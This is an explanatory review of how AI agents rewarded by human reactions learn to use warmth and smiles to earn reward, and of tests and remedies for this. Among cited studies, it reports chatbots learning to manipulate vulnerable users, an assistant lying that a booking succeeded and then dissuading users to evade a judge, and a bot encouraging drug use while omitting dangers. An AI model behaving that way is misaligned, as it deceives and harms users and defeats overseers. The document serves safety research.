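*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger trial, which tested artificial voices in conversation. The 981 participants used ChatGPT for 28 days and agreed to use it for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choice.

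Both voices used the same underlying system with different written instructions. The engaging voice was to be "delightful, spirited, and captivating", to express feelings and to reflect the user's emotions. The neutral voice was to be "formal, composed, and efficient". The instructions changed the words as well as the tone, so the trial can't separate their effects. The instructions also stayed the same throughout, so the trial tested exposure to a fixed voice rather than to one that learns from people's reactions.

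| Measure | Text | Neutral voice | Engaging voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes of use per day | 4.35 | 5.56 | 6.16 |
| ChatGPT messages showing empathy | 47% | 29% | 43% |
| Loneliness (1–4), difference from text | – | −0.04 | −0.03 |
| Time with other people (0–5), difference from text | – | +0.01 | +0.03 |
| Emotional dependence on the chatbot (1–5), difference from text | – | −0.07 | −0.11 |
| Problematic use (1–5), difference from text | – | −0.03 | −0.04 |

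Fang and colleagues report that both voices were associated with significantly less loneliness, dependence and problematic use than text at the end of the trial, after adjusting for people's starting levels and how long they used ChatGPT each day. The differences are tiny, the largest being about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale.

These results are also less certain than they look. The analysis should have used one final answer from each of the 981 participants, but its printed standard errors and degrees of freedom match 4,905 answers, or five per person. If it counted everyone five times, the true margins of error are about 2.2 times as wide as printed. The difference in dependence with the engaging voice would then still be significant, its difference in problematic use would be borderline, and the other differences could easily be due to chance. A second analysis, which used every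 week's answers and accounted for repeated answers from the same people, found no significant effect of either voice, though it could have missed an effect that appeared only near the end.

Loneliness fell slightly across the whole trial over the month, but the trial had no comparison group without a chatbot, so the fall might have had nothing to do with ChatGPT. Only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled completed the study, so the results describe people who were willing to stay in it.

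### More time, but no more emotion

The engaging voice sounded happier than the neutral one, according to software that recognises emotion in speech. People told it more facts and thoughts about themselves, but they expressed about the same amount of feeling to both voices. They used as many emotional words with the neutral voice, or more. Fang and colleagues conclude that a more emotionally engaging voice does not necessarily lead users to express more emotion in return.

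*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) found much the same in the trial's conversations. The engaging voice gave more emotional cues, such as affection and personal questions, than the neutral one, but users did not consistently give more in return.

These findings count against the idea that a lively voice always gets an emotional reply, but they are about what people said rather than how they sounded. Neumann and Strack's participants imitated a tone while repeating a fixed text, and an analysis of their words would have missed the imitation.

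The engaging voice had a clearer effect on time, with people using it for 36 seconds a day (about 11%) longer than the neutral voice. Rewarding an assistant for minutes of conversation would therefore have favored the engaging style, but rewarding it for users' emotional words would not.

People also made more small talk with the engaging voice and asked the neutral voice for more facts, advice and explanations. The extra minutes may have been enjoyable, but they are not evidence that the assistant was more useful.

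A reward based on time would also give some users far more influence than others. The heaviest user averaged 27.65 minutes a day, more than five times the overall average of 5.32. Phang and colleagues report that the most common condition among the top tenth of users was the engaging voice with no set topic. Heavy users tended to end the month lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot. The trial did not control how long people talked, so lonely people may have talked more. But an assistant trained to increase talking time would still learn disproportionately from heavy users.

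### Why people who choose voice are different

In a preliminary analysis of 398,707 conversations from ordinary ChatGPT use, Phang and colleagues found that most of their signs of emotional use were three to ten times as common in voice conversations as in text. But in the trial, where the researchers assigned people to voice or text, text conversations were more emotional than voice conversations.

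One explanation is that people who want an emotional conversation tend to choose voice. The ordinary conversations also included an older voice mode, which turned speech into text before the language model answered, so the model could not respond to the user's tone. Signs of emotional use were slightly more common in that mode than in the newer one, which processes the sound directly. Emotional use may therefore depend more on who chooses to talk aloud than on the effect of the assistant's voice. A company that trained on its ordinary conversations could mistake this difference between users for an effect of the voice.

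### The experiment nobody seems to have published

EVI can measure emotion in the user's voice and change the emotion in its own, which are the two abilities the expression route needs. But neither Hume AI's published tests nor the ChatGPT trial measured whether training on listeners' reactions makes an assistant sound more cheerful and whether that cheerfulness then raises its reward. No other public study seems to have either.

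Hume AI offers developers complete transcripts with timestamps and emotion data, according to its *Empathic Voice Interface* page. Its documentation also encourages them to use measures of expression to improve their applications. A developer could therefore train an assistant on how its callers sound, whether or not Hume AI trained EVI that way.

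## What the cases share, and when a learner finds the effect

Hume AI has not published the reward it used to train EVI, but researchers have described seven other systems that learned from real or simulated human reactions. The table compares them with Diego-San, the robot whose researchers set its smile timing.

| System | What earned reward | What it could vary | Learned or programmed | Change in expression | Separate measure of quality |
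|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diego-San, Ruvolo and colleagues (2015) | Nothing | When to smile | Programmed | None learned | Students' ratings of the robot |
| Tega, Gordon and colleagues (2016) | Child's positive expression and engagement | Six emotional reactions, or none | Learned, starting from mirroring | Different for each child, direction not reported | Spanish words, but no comparison between robots |
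| Drawing program, Jaques and colleagues (2018) | Viewers' amusement and contentment, without sadness or concentration | The sketch, including any face in it | Learned | Cats with larger, smiling faces | Viewers preferred its sketches |
| Reeti, Weber and colleagues (2018) | Smiles and laughter | Jokes, grimaces and sounds | Learned | Favourites emerged, but not reported which | Questionnaires, with no clear gain |
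| Chatbots, Jaques and colleagues (2019) | Mostly users' sentiment, laughter and longer replies | Wording | Learned from stored conversations | More cheerful and supportive | Ratings no better than the original model's |
| RLVER, Wang and colleagues (2025) | Simulated user's mood | Wording | Learned, with instructions to be warm | More praise and empathy | Little change in maths, coding or following instructions |
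| LUSTER, Feng and colleagues (2025) | Simulated user's emotion, task success or both | Wording and tone | Learned | More warm endings when trained on both | Emotion reward alone lowered task success with one model and raised it with another |
| EIBench, Zhu and colleagues (2026) | Less anger and more trust in a simulated user | Wording | Learned | Not counted | Better scores on other tests of emotional skill |

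The systems that produce words or drawings became warmer in every case where researchers described how the output changed. Nobody reported which expressions the robots Tega and Reeti came to use most. Both robots also learned from one person at a time, so they had far fewer reactions to learn from.

More reward went with better work in the drawing program but not in the 2019 chatbots.

### Five conditions for learning

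An agent can learn to earn reward through its expressions if all of these are true:

1. It can vary its expression.
2. Its reward depends on the person's display.
3. Its expression affects that display, so *b* is not zero.
4. The effect comes soon enough for training to credit the expression.
5. It tries the expression, starts out using it, or learns from stored examples of it.

The learning doesn't happen if any one of these conditions is missing. Park and colleagues kept Tega's expressiveness the same for every child, so the robot could not learn to smile more. The pizza-making robot of Candon and colleagues ignored people's faces, so it got no reward when someone smiled back.

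The sensor does not have to be very accurate. On recordings of people it was not trained on, Reeti's laughter software had an accuracy of 84%, averaged over laughter and other sounds. If a grimace makes people laugh 10 percentage points more often, such software will register a difference of about 6.8 points (10 × (0.84 − 0.16)). When people laugh about half the time, a learner needs roughly twice as many trials to find the effect as it would with a perfect sensor.

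Smiles that people return automatically are easier to credit to the right action than laughter at a joke, because they tend to come sooner. According to the review *Facial mimicry in its social setting*, people's facial muscles start to copy an expression within half a second. Amusement can take longer. Weber and colleagues noticed that some students laughed only after Reeti had begun its next action, because they needed time to understand the joke. The joke then received too little reward, and the next action could be rewarded for the laughter. This did not happen often, but it means that the reward can undervalue good jokes relative to smiles that people return automatically.

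In a long conversation, a single reward at the end makes credit harder to assign. Suppose there are ten replies, each adding an equal amount of independent noise to the final score. The noise is then √10, or about 3.2, times as large as for one reply, and a learner needs ten times as many conversations to see the effect of one friendly remark. Zhu and colleagues avoid this by also scoring each reply:

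reward for a reply = ½ × (fall in negative emotion / 100) + ½ × (rise in trust / 100)

A reply that lowers anger by 4 points and raises trust by 2 earns a reward of 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.03. Rewarding such small changes makes it easier for the agent to learn which replies help, but also which pleasantries improve a rating by a point.

An agent also learns nothing about situations it never encounters. Gordon and colleagues found that the children playing with Tega never looked unhappy for long, so the robot could not learn how to react to an unhappy child. The 2019 chatbots could not experiment during training, but their stored conversations came from more than 40 models that wrote in different ways, so the data still included the results of varied behaviour.

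### Why no plan is needed

Nothing in these conditions requires the agent to understand people or intend to influence them. Tega used a standard method called SARSA, which stores one number for each reaction in each situation. Leaving aside rewards that come later, the robot updated it like this:

new value = old value + learning rate × (reward − old value)

Suppose in some situation the value of laughing is 50 and the value of looking thoughtful is 52. Tega tries a laugh, the child smiles, and the reward is 60. With a learning rate of 0.5, which Tega used in its first session, the value of laughing rises to 55. Tega will now choose laughing over looking thoughtful in that situation, except when it picks a reaction at random. The calculation contains no description of the child and no prediction that a laugh will produce a smile.

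Reasoning can still help when rewards are scarce. Wang and colleagues trained some models with a strict simulated user that accepted 33% of the model's strategies, compared with 52% for the standard one. After this training, a model that wrote out its reasoning before replying scored 66.4 on the standard test, while one that replied without doing so scored 19.8, barely up from 13.3. They suggest that the strict user gave too little feedback for weaker models to discover what worked. The reasoning models may have found better replies to try, although both kinds already had instructions to improve the user's mood.

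### How many trials it takes

People's reactions vary for many reasons, so an agent may need many attempts to find out whether smiling increases its reward. If it tries a smile and a neutral face *n* times each, the difference between the two average rewards has a standard error of √(2/*n*) standard deviations.

Statisticians often ask for an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of a false alarm. The true difference must then be about 2.8 standard errors. Setting *d* = 2.8 × √(2/*n*) and solving for *n* gives:

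trials of each action ≈ 16 / *d*²

| Effect size *d* | Trials of each action | An effect of about this size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 25 | The most effective happy picture on reported happiness |
| 0.5 | 64 | Enhanced smiles on people's feelings after a conversation |
| 0.2 | 400 | The trained sketches on viewers' amusement |
| 0.02 | 40,000 | Hiding positive Facebook posts on users' positive words |

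An agent needs four times as many trials to find an effect half as large. The examples are only a rough guide, because experiments often average many reactions from each person, which reduces noise and makes *d* larger. An agent learns from single reactions, so it doesn't get this benefit.

An agent also needs many trials to learn what causes a rare reaction, even when it has a strong influence on that reaction. Suppose users laugh in 1% of their replies to a plain message and 2% of their replies to a cheerful one. Cheerfulness doubles the laughter, but *d* is only about 0.08, so an agent needs roughly 2,400 messages of each kind to detect the difference. Jaques and colleagues describe laughter as extremely rare in their chatbots' conversations, but they had 14,232 stored exchanges to learn from.

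Reeti had 25 actions with each listener. In half of its learning sessions it used one category at least ten times, leaving at most 15 actions for six or more other categories, or about two or three each. With so few trials, it could reliably detect only a difference of about two standard deviations, far larger than any effect in the table. Pooling all 24 learning sessions would have given it 600 actions. If half had included a grimace, the robot could have detected an average effect of about 0.23 standard deviations, but it would have learned what amuses students in general rather than what amuses each listener.

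Tega had 168 values to learn for each child. Detecting a large effect reliably takes 25 trials, and 25 trials of each value would have required 4,200 reactions from a preschooler. The learning rate set another limit, since the robot gave recent rewards more weight than old ones. At a rate of 0.5, an estimate is about as reliable as an average of three readings. At 0.1, the rate Tega used in its last three sessions, it is about as reliable as an average of 19, which is still fewer than 25, however long the robot practises.

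A chatbot service can detect much smaller effects. If it has a million conversations a day and tries two tones equally often, it will take about two hours to collect the 80,000 conversations needed to detect an effect of 0.02. An influence too weak for a psychologist to find in a laboratory can therefore shape a widely used product.

### Drifting towards a smile

A learning agent doesn't wait for statistical significance before it changes. Many systems, including language models, learn by small adjustments in whatever direction seems to increase the reward, a method called gradient learning. In a simple version, *p* is the probability that the agent smiles, and after every action its tendency to smile changes:

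after a smile: learning rate × (reward − average reward) × (1 − *p*)

after a neutral face: −learning rate × (reward − average reward) × *p*

A better-than-average reward after a smile makes smiling more likely, and a better-than-average reward after a neutral face makes it less likely. Most of these changes are noise, and over many actions the noise tends to cancel out. What remains is an average change per action of:

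learning rate × *p* × (1 − *p*) × *b*

This is positive whenever *b* is positive, however small. With an effect size of 0.2, a standard experiment would need 400 trials of each action to detect it. After only 50 of each, smiling has the higher average reward 84% of the time, and an agent that smiles about half the time will probably have moved towards smiling. If a company ran 1,000 separate copies, each learning from its own user, about 840 would have moved towards smiling by then.

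But about 500 of the copies would drift towards smiling even if *b* were zero. A single robot becoming more cheerful is therefore weak evidence that cheerfulness increases its reward, just as Reeti's preference for certain categories is weak evidence that they were funnier.

The drift also depends on how often the agent smiles at the start. For an agent that smiles half the time, *p* × (1 − *p*) is 0.25. For one that smiles once in a hundred actions, it is about 0.01, so learning is 25 times slower. An agent that never smiles does not drift at all. A language model can already write warmly, so it starts with an advantage over a robot that must find the right facial expression by chance.

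### When a smile beats a better answer

To see when an agent would give up quality for warmth, set *a* to 1 and ignore the noise:

reaction = quality + *b* × expression

A neutral answer of quality 0.7 earns a reward of 0.7. A smiling answer of quality 0.5 earns 0.5 + *b*, so it earns more than the neutral one once *b* exceeds 0.2. At *b* = 0.3, the worse answer earns 0.8.

If the agent can give the better answer and smile as well, it earns 0.7 + *b*, which is more than either other option earns. When smiling carries no penalty, any *b* above zero makes this the best choice, and the person still gets the better answer.

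In practice an agent can often choose how much warmth to add. Suppose it devotes a share *s* of a reply to pleasantries, and quality falls slowly at first and then faster:

reaction = 0.7 − 0.4*s*² + *b* × *s*

The best share of the reply to spend on pleasantries is *b* / 0.8. With *b* at 0.2, the agent spends a quarter of the reply on them and quality falls by 0.025. With *b* at 0.4, it spends half and quality falls by 0.1, so doubling *b* quadruples the loss of quality. A weak effect may make the agent noticeably friendlier and its work hardly worse, a change people could easily overlook or even welcome.

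With the KL penalty used in the 2019 chatbots, a word that earns 0.1 extra reward becomes only about 5% more likely relative to the alternatives. The penalty therefore limits the shift when *b* is small but does not reverse it.

### How quickly the response fades

So far *b* has been fixed, but people get used to things. Serholt and Barendregt (2016), in *Robots Tutoring Children*, filmed 30 pupils aged 10 to 13 at a Swedish school as they learned map reading from Nao, a small humanoid robot. Each pupil had three sessions during a three-and-a-half-month trial. The robot started each session by greeting the pupil and asking whether they were ready. From the second session on, it also praised something they had done well the time before.

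Pupils smiled, glanced, spoke and gestured less often in response to the greeting over the three sessions, but the decline was slow and the responses did not disappear. After the praise, smiles and spoken replies declined somewhat, while gestures and glances at the robot's face held steady or increased slightly. Nao's face doesn't move, so the pupils were responding to its words and gestures rather than to a smile.

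Some pupils asked the researcher whether the praise depended on how they had done. They may have valued it less if they had learned that it did not. A few pupils were very sociable with the robot at first but later ignored it. They seemed disappointed by what it could do, and most were among the oldest.

Younger children also lose interest in the task itself. In *Engagement in longitudinal child-robot language learning interactions*, five-year-olds in the Netherlands had seven English lessons, some children with a robot and a tablet and others with only the tablet. Engagement with the task fell in every group. If people tire of the lesson as well as the smile, *a* falls along with *b*, and smiling may remain as attractive as before relative to teaching better.

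These studies suggest that responses to a robot's friendliness can last for several sessions. Nobody appears to have shown people the same robot smile for weeks and recorded how often they smiled back, so how quickly *b* fades is unknown. If *b* fell by 10% each session, it would be 39% of its original value in the tenth. An agent that had not yet found the effect would then need almost seven times as many trials to find it as at the start.

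Fading therefore protects well when a robot learns slowly from one child, but poorly when a service constantly gains new users. Fading also favors variety, which may have helped the random version of Reeti. An agent that can track its past actions might learn to rotate its expressions rather than give them up.

### Smiles that seem fake

A smile that seems fake can lower *b* or make it negative. In *The Perception and Mimicry of Facial Movements Predict Judgments of Smile Authenticity*, people copied the smiles they saw, and their mimicry was related to how genuine they judged the smiles. People may copy a smile less because it looks false, or it may look false because they haven't copied it. Either way, an unconvincing smile would probably bring fewer smiles in return. Michael, the constantly smiling tutor, seems to have lowered students' mood.

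But this discourages only the expressions that fail. An agent with several smiles to choose from would learn to drop the creepy ones and keep the ones people return, so its smiles would tend to become more convincing.

### Settings that change the response

The same expression can have opposite effects in different settings. Hofree and colleagues found that students frowned when the Einstein android smiled as their opponent in a dice game, where its smile meant bad news for them. In that setting, *b* is negative for a smile and positive for a frown.

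The person's own expression matters too. In *Neural mechanisms underlying the interactive exchange of facial emotional expressions*, 37 people first made a happy, neutral or angry face at a virtual agent, which then responded with a happy or angry one. People who had smiled first showed more activity in the cheek muscle when the agent looked happy than when it looked angry (*d* = 0.57). The difference was smaller after a neutral face (0.33) and almost absent after an angry one (0.03), and neither was statistically significant. Part of the effect may come from the agent's angry face cutting people's smiles short. Still, an agent would probably gain more by smiling back at someone than by trying to cheer up someone who looks angry.

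Being watched may increase *b*. *The effect of being watched on facial EMG and autonomic activity* reports that people's cheek muscles responded more distinctly to another person's smile when they believed the other person could see them. If people respond to machines in the same way, a robot with an obvious camera would get more smiles back than one that seems blind.

When the effect of smiling varies between settings, an agent can still learn to exploit it if it can tell the settings apart. Suppose smiling adds 0.3 to the reward in half of all situations and subtracts 0.3 in the other half. An agent that can't distinguish the two kinds of situation gains nothing on average from smiling, but one that can will smile only where it raises the reward and gain 0.15 on average.

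### Differences between people

People also differ in how readily they smile. Some of the Swedish pupils rarely smiled and nodded at the robot instead. Others seemed unwilling to be sociable with a machine, or worried about looking foolish on camera. These differences don't change the average *b*, but they add noise when an agent compares one person's reaction with another's.

Suppose people's usual levels of smiling have a standard deviation of 2, and each person's smiling varies from moment to moment with a standard deviation of 1. An agent that compares different people faces both kinds of variation, with a combined standard deviation of √(2² + 1²), or about 2.2. An agent that compares each person only with themselves removes the differences between people, which cuts the variance from 5 to 1, so it needs about a fifth as many trials. Jaques and colleagues did something similar with the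 drawing program by scoring every expression against the viewer's own average.

People also differ in *b* itself. An agent with one policy for everyone responds to the average, so a minority who dislike its cheerfulness may have to put up with it. A separate policy for each person would avoid this but would have little data to learn from, as Tega's did. A language model can combine the two approaches by using clues in what people write to treat similar users alike. Williams and Carroll's models did this with simulated users, learning to manipulate only the vulnerable 2%.

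## Testing for the behaviour and removing the reward for it

Whether an agent should learn to make people laugh depends on its task. Making people laugh is the job of a robot comedian such as Reeti, and a well-timed grimace is part of the act. A tutor is meant to help a child learn, and the child's smile is only a proxy for that.

### When eliciting a smile is a fault

A good mood has value in itself, including the better mood that people reported after talking to GPT-4 in the experiment by Heffner and colleagues. A lonely person who wants cheerful company and gets it has no obvious reason to complain, and we don't usually accuse a human teacher of cheating for smiling at the class.

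A company that compares two versions of a tutor by counting smiles may pick the friendlier one even if the other teaches better. People in a good mood may also be less inclined to question poor advice, and they may not know why they are in a good mood. Most participants in the avatar experiment by Oh and colleagues never suspected that software had enlarged their partner's smiles.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate. Their example is a person's political beliefs. They argue that designers should remove an agent's incentive to influence those beliefs rather than try to specify the right ones for it to encourage. Mood is delicate too, although most people would mind a machine cheering them up much less than one changing their politics.

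Two useful tests are whether people would accept the effect if they knew about it, and whether anything else they wanted got worse. Comedy passes the first test, since the audience knows that the comedian is trying to make it laugh. The companion app that begged users to stay fails it, since many people wanted to stop using the app once they saw the tactic. A smiling tutor probably passes if the children learn as much as they would have otherwise, which can't be judged from the smiles.

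### Measuring both routes at once

The most direct test varies the quality of the work and the agent's expression separately. Suppose a tutor gives a good or a poor explanation, with a warm or a neutral face, and picks the combination at random each time. A camera then records how many seconds per minute the child smiles. These numbers are invented:

| | Neutral face | Warm face |
|---|---|---|
| Poor explanation | 10 | 16 |
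| Good explanation | 18 | 30 |

Through the task route, a better explanation adds 8 seconds with a neutral face and 14 with a warm one, or 11 on average. Through the expression route, a warm face adds 6 seconds to a poor explanation and 12 to a good one, or 9 on average. A poor explanation with a warm face gets 16 seconds, nearly as many as the 18 for a good explanation with a neutral face, so a tutor that finds teaching hard could make up most of the difference by smiling.

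The two effects aren't additive here, because the smile is worth twice as much after a good explanation as after a poor one. That gives the tutor an extra reason to teach well. The opposite pattern would be more worrying, because the tutor could use smiles to cover up its mistakes. Detecting a difference in the smile's effect between good and poor explanations takes about four times as many trials as detecting an average effect of the same size.

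Giving children bad lessons on purpose is hard to justify, so researchers might compare a good explanation with an ordinary one, or give a poor one and correct it straight afterwards.

With a chatbot, it is hard to change the tone without changing the content. One approach is to edit finished replies. *RewardExplainer* (2026) includes instructions for a language model to remove one feature from a response and change as little else as possible. Under these instructions, removing a feature doesn't mean expressing its opposite, so a test of warmth would compare a warm reply with a neutral one. Comparing it with a cold reply might make *b* look too large, because the coldness itself might put people off.

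### When warmth changes the work

Researchers can measure how people respond to a model's tone by editing its replies after it has written them. Training the model to be warmer can change what it says as well as its tone.

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, had 3,667 chatbot replies rewritten to sound warmer while keeping the same content, then trained five language models on them. The warmer models gave more wrong answers on all four question sets, which covered medicine, general facts, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Their error rate was higher by an average of 7.4 percentage points. When users said they were sad, the gap between the warm and original models widened to 11.9 points.

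The researchers also trained two of the models on cold versions of the same replies. These cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower, which suggests that the warmth, rather than the extra training, caused the errors. Nobody rewarded the models for users' reactions, so the experiment doesn't show a model discovering that warmth earns reward. But it suggests that a reward which makes a model warmer could also make it less accurate, even if the model never chooses between a kind reply and a correct one.

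### Tests on an agent that has already learned

If an agent's reward has gone up during training, researchers can replay it with its old expressions and see how much of the gain remains. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a tutor got 14 seconds of smiling per minute before training and gets 24 now. With its new teaching and old expressions it gets 17, so 7 of the 10 extra seconds depend on the new expressions. Researchers can check this by combining the old teaching with the new expressions. If that gives 20 seconds, the new expressions add 6, which is close to the first estimate.

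An agent may also have learned when to smile rather than how much. Comparing it with a control like Diego-San's replay program, which smiled as much but did not respond to the student, would show whether the timing matters.

Researchers can also track an agent's expression throughout training. Ibrahim and colleagues scored warmth by using a small language model to compare how likely a text was after "The friend said" and after "The stranger said". Choosing such a measure in advance avoids the problem in the 2019 chatbot study, where the researchers picked their cheerful phrases after noticing the new tone. For a robot, the measure should cover frowns as well as smiles, given the results of the android's dice game. Because some agents become more cheerful by chance, researchers also need to compare the agent with copies trained on shuffled rewards.

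The last test compares the reward with an outcome that the agent can't improve just by being charming. For Tega, this could be the number of Spanish words a child remembers a week later, when someone else tests the child with the robot out of the room. If the reward rises but the number of words doesn't, the smiles are no longer a sign of learning.

However, the outcome being tested has to match the work the agent does. Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from one small model on one test, so those tests would have missed most of the damage. Williams and Carroll likewise found that training on user feedback often made no difference to their models' scores on public tests of flattery and toxicity. When only 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable, the scores were the same as before training. Testers therefore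 need to examine the conversations the agent was trained on, and to assess its behaviour with sad or dependent users separately.

### Fixing, randomising or subtracting the smile

The simplest remedy is to keep the agent's expression the same while it learns. The expression then adds the same amount to every reward and can't favour one action over another. Park and colleagues did this with the storytelling robot Tega. However, this prevents the robot from learning when a child needs encouragement. It also works only for the expressions that designers think to fix, so a robot whose face doesn't change could still learn to give compliments.

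Random expressions prevent the agent from linking its smiles to particular explanations, provided that training updates only the agent's choice of explanation. They add noise, which slows learning, and some smiles will come at bad moments, such as when a child is upset. But they also give designers the data they need to estimate *b*.

With that estimate, they could let the agent choose its expression and subtract the expected benefit:

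corrected reward = reaction − estimated *b* × agent's expression

In the invented two-by-two example, the average *b* is 9. After a good explanation, a smile would earn 30 − 9 = 21, more than the 18 for a neutral face. After a poor one, it would earn 16 − 9 = 7, less than the 10 for a neutral face. The tutor would learn to smile after good explanations and stop smiling after poor ones, even if a struggling child needed the smile more. Subtracting 12 after good explanations and 6 after poor ones would remove the incentive in both cases, but designers would need a separate estimate for each kind of situation, and perhaps for each person.

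Stored conversations are a poor source for these estimates. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) points out that users' aims can affect both what they ask and which answers they prefer. Similarly, a user's mood can affect both the bot's tone and the user's next message. Randomising the tone removes the mood's effect on it. Estimates also go out of date, because the agent will move towards whatever expressions the measure misses.

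A related approach would stop an agent from charming only the people most susceptible to it. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) proposes ways to train language models so that selected demographic details about the user don't affect their answers. Extending this to signs of loneliness or dependence could prevent the targeting that Williams and Carroll observed, but it would also prevent a model from being gentler with someone who needs it.

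### Asking someone who never met the agent

Designers could instead take reactions from people who see the result but not the agent. A teacher who looks at a child's worksheet can't return the robot's smile, so *b* is zero. But the teacher's time costs money, and a worksheet won't get much of a facial reaction. The teacher also can't tell whether the robot frightened the child.

This works less well when the expression is part of the result. The people who reacted to the drawing program's sketches never saw an agent, but the program still learned to draw smiling cats. A chatbot's reply contains both the help and the warmth, so someone would have to remove the warmth before an observer read the reply.

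Outside judges can also miss some forms of manipulation. Williams and Carroll expect paid raters to be harder to manipulate than users, because the model usually knows nothing about the rater and can use only tactics that work on raters in general. They did not test paid raters, but they did use a language model as an outside judge to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In one task, an assistant failed to book a ticket because of an error the user couldn't see. Without the judge, the assistant learned to say that the booking had succeeded. When the judge filtered the training data, the assistant stopped lying but learned to talk users out of the trip, which the judge was less likely to detect.

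Uesato and colleagues (2020) proposed another way to separate the agent from its judge, called decoupled approval, which Farquhar and colleagues summarise. The agent takes one action, and the person gives feedback on a different one. If the agent smiles, the smile may put the person in a generous mood, but their feedback is credited to the other action. This requires deliberate feedback, since a person's facial expressions react to what has just happened and can't be used to judge a different action.

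### Waiting for results

If the reward also depends on a later result, such as a vocabulary test, good teaching earns more. In the invented example, half of the reward could come from seconds of smiling and half from a test on which children average 30 points after a good explanation and 10 after a poor one. The good explanation with a neutral face would then earn ½ × 18 + ½ × 30 = 24, and the poor one with a smile would earn ½ × 16 + ½ × 10 = 13. Without the test, they earned 18 and 16.

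However, the smile still adds 6 points to the good explanation and 3 to the poor one, half of what it added before. Designers could count the child's smiles only if the child passes the test, which would remove the reward for smiles during a failed lesson. Either way, waiting for the test slows learning.

A delayed reward also fails if the later result is another opinion the agent can influence. In one of Williams and Carroll's tasks, simulated users were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as trying a drug. Those who went ahead had a good experience and rated the chatbot more highly later in the conversation. The chatbot learned to encourage users to go ahead and to leave out the dangers. The researchers acknowledge that this setup is unrealistic, but it shows that rewarding a later reaction can give an agent a reason to change what people do in the meantime.

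### Ignoring one causal path

Farquhar and colleagues propose changing what the agent maximises so that it gets no credit for effects that travel along chosen causal paths. They use causal influence diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects and end at the agent's reward. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) explains that such a diagram shows what an agent could have an incentive to control. In the version Farquhar and colleagues use, this is anything on a path of arrows from the agent's action to its reward.

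The method has three steps:

1. Mark the part of the world that the agent should not use as a means to its goal.
2. Estimate what that part would have been like if the agent had taken some default action.
3. Reward the agent as if that had happened, while counting the real effects of its action on everything else.

In the simplest example, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 point and the short route earns 10, but a person is standing on the short route, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and takes the short route. The new objective calculates the reward as if the person were still standing there, so the agent gains nothing by pushing and takes the long route. If the person falls in by accident, the agent will take the short route.

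For a tutor, marking the child's mood would go too far. Children also smile at reading a hard word because it pleases them, so the task route runs through mood as well. A better choice is to cut only the arrow from the robot's expression to the child's reaction:

reward = expected reaction to the same explanation with a neutral face

In the invented example, a good explanation then earns 18 and a poor one earns 10, whether or not the robot tutor smiles. The tutor is rewarded for teaching well and is neither rewarded nor penalised for smiling, so its designers can decide how friendly it should be. This gives the same result as subtracting a separate estimate for each situation.

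Random expressions would provide the data needed for a single explanation. Over a whole lesson, an early smile might hold the child's attention, which helps the child learn and leads to more smiles later. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments alone can't separate such paths over several steps, so designers need a simulation or extra assumptions. Designers also have to draw the right diagram and may have to measure states of mind that are hard to observe.

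An agent can still influence people after its incentive to do so is removed. Farquhar and colleagues also tested their method on a simulated recommender system whose users became more interested in whatever topics it showed them. The new objective slowed the change in users' tastes with little loss of accuracy, but even random recommendations changed their tastes somewhat. Similarly, a tutor with no incentive to charm children might still charm them by accident.

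In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) penalise a recommender for its influence on users' preferences. They train a model of users on past behaviour and use it to predict how preferences would change under a new recommender. They compare this with the predicted change under random recommendations, which they treat as roughly natural, and penalise the difference. In simulations, the penalised recommender avoided manipulating users and still held their interest.

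Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty can also apply to harmless or welcome changes. A child who comes to love reading because of a good tutor has changed more than a child with a random tutor, so the good tutor could be penalised.

### Why a KL penalty is not enough

The 2019 chatbots became more cheerful despite a KL penalty, which measures how far a model's wording has drifted from the original model's, regardless of why the reward went up. If the original model opens half of its replies warmly, a model that always does so has drifted by log 2, or about 0.7, per reply. Making a single unlikely word ten times as likely adds about 2.3 to the drift each time the model uses it. A penalty strong enough to prevent the warm openings would therefore also hold back many improvements in the model's work.

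Small changes to a model's replies can add up to serious harm. Williams and Carroll started with a safety-trained model that behaved well in nearly all of their tests, but it learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds of training. They suggest that their training method was good at finding ways to raise the reward by subtly changing harmless replies.

### What researchers have tried

Few of these remedies have been tried on agents that can express emotion, and none of the trials below measured how much a remedy reduced an agent's use of emotional expression to elicit rewarded reactions.

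| Remedy | Trial on an expressive agent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed expressiveness | Tega choosing stories | Children learned more words than with a fixed series of stories, but no robot was free to vary its expressiveness |
| Random expression | Reeti, as a comparison only | About as much smiling and laughter as with the learning robot |
| Subtracting the smile's share | None found | – |
| Observers who don't see the agent | None found | – |
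| Adding task results to the reward | Tega choosing stories, and LUSTER with simulated users | LUSTER completed more tasks than with a reward for emotion alone |
| Ignoring a causal path | None found, only simulations of other tasks | Less change in simulated users' tastes |
| Penalising influence on users | None found, only simulated recommenders | Less manipulation of simulated users |
| KL penalty | Chatbots in 2019 and 2020 | Better English, but the 2019 bots still became more cheerful |

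### The European ban on inferring emotions

The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and education institutions, except for medical or safety reasons, so agents there generally cannot use such systems as a source of reward. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and enforcement began on 2 August 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but left the wording of this ban unchanged, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

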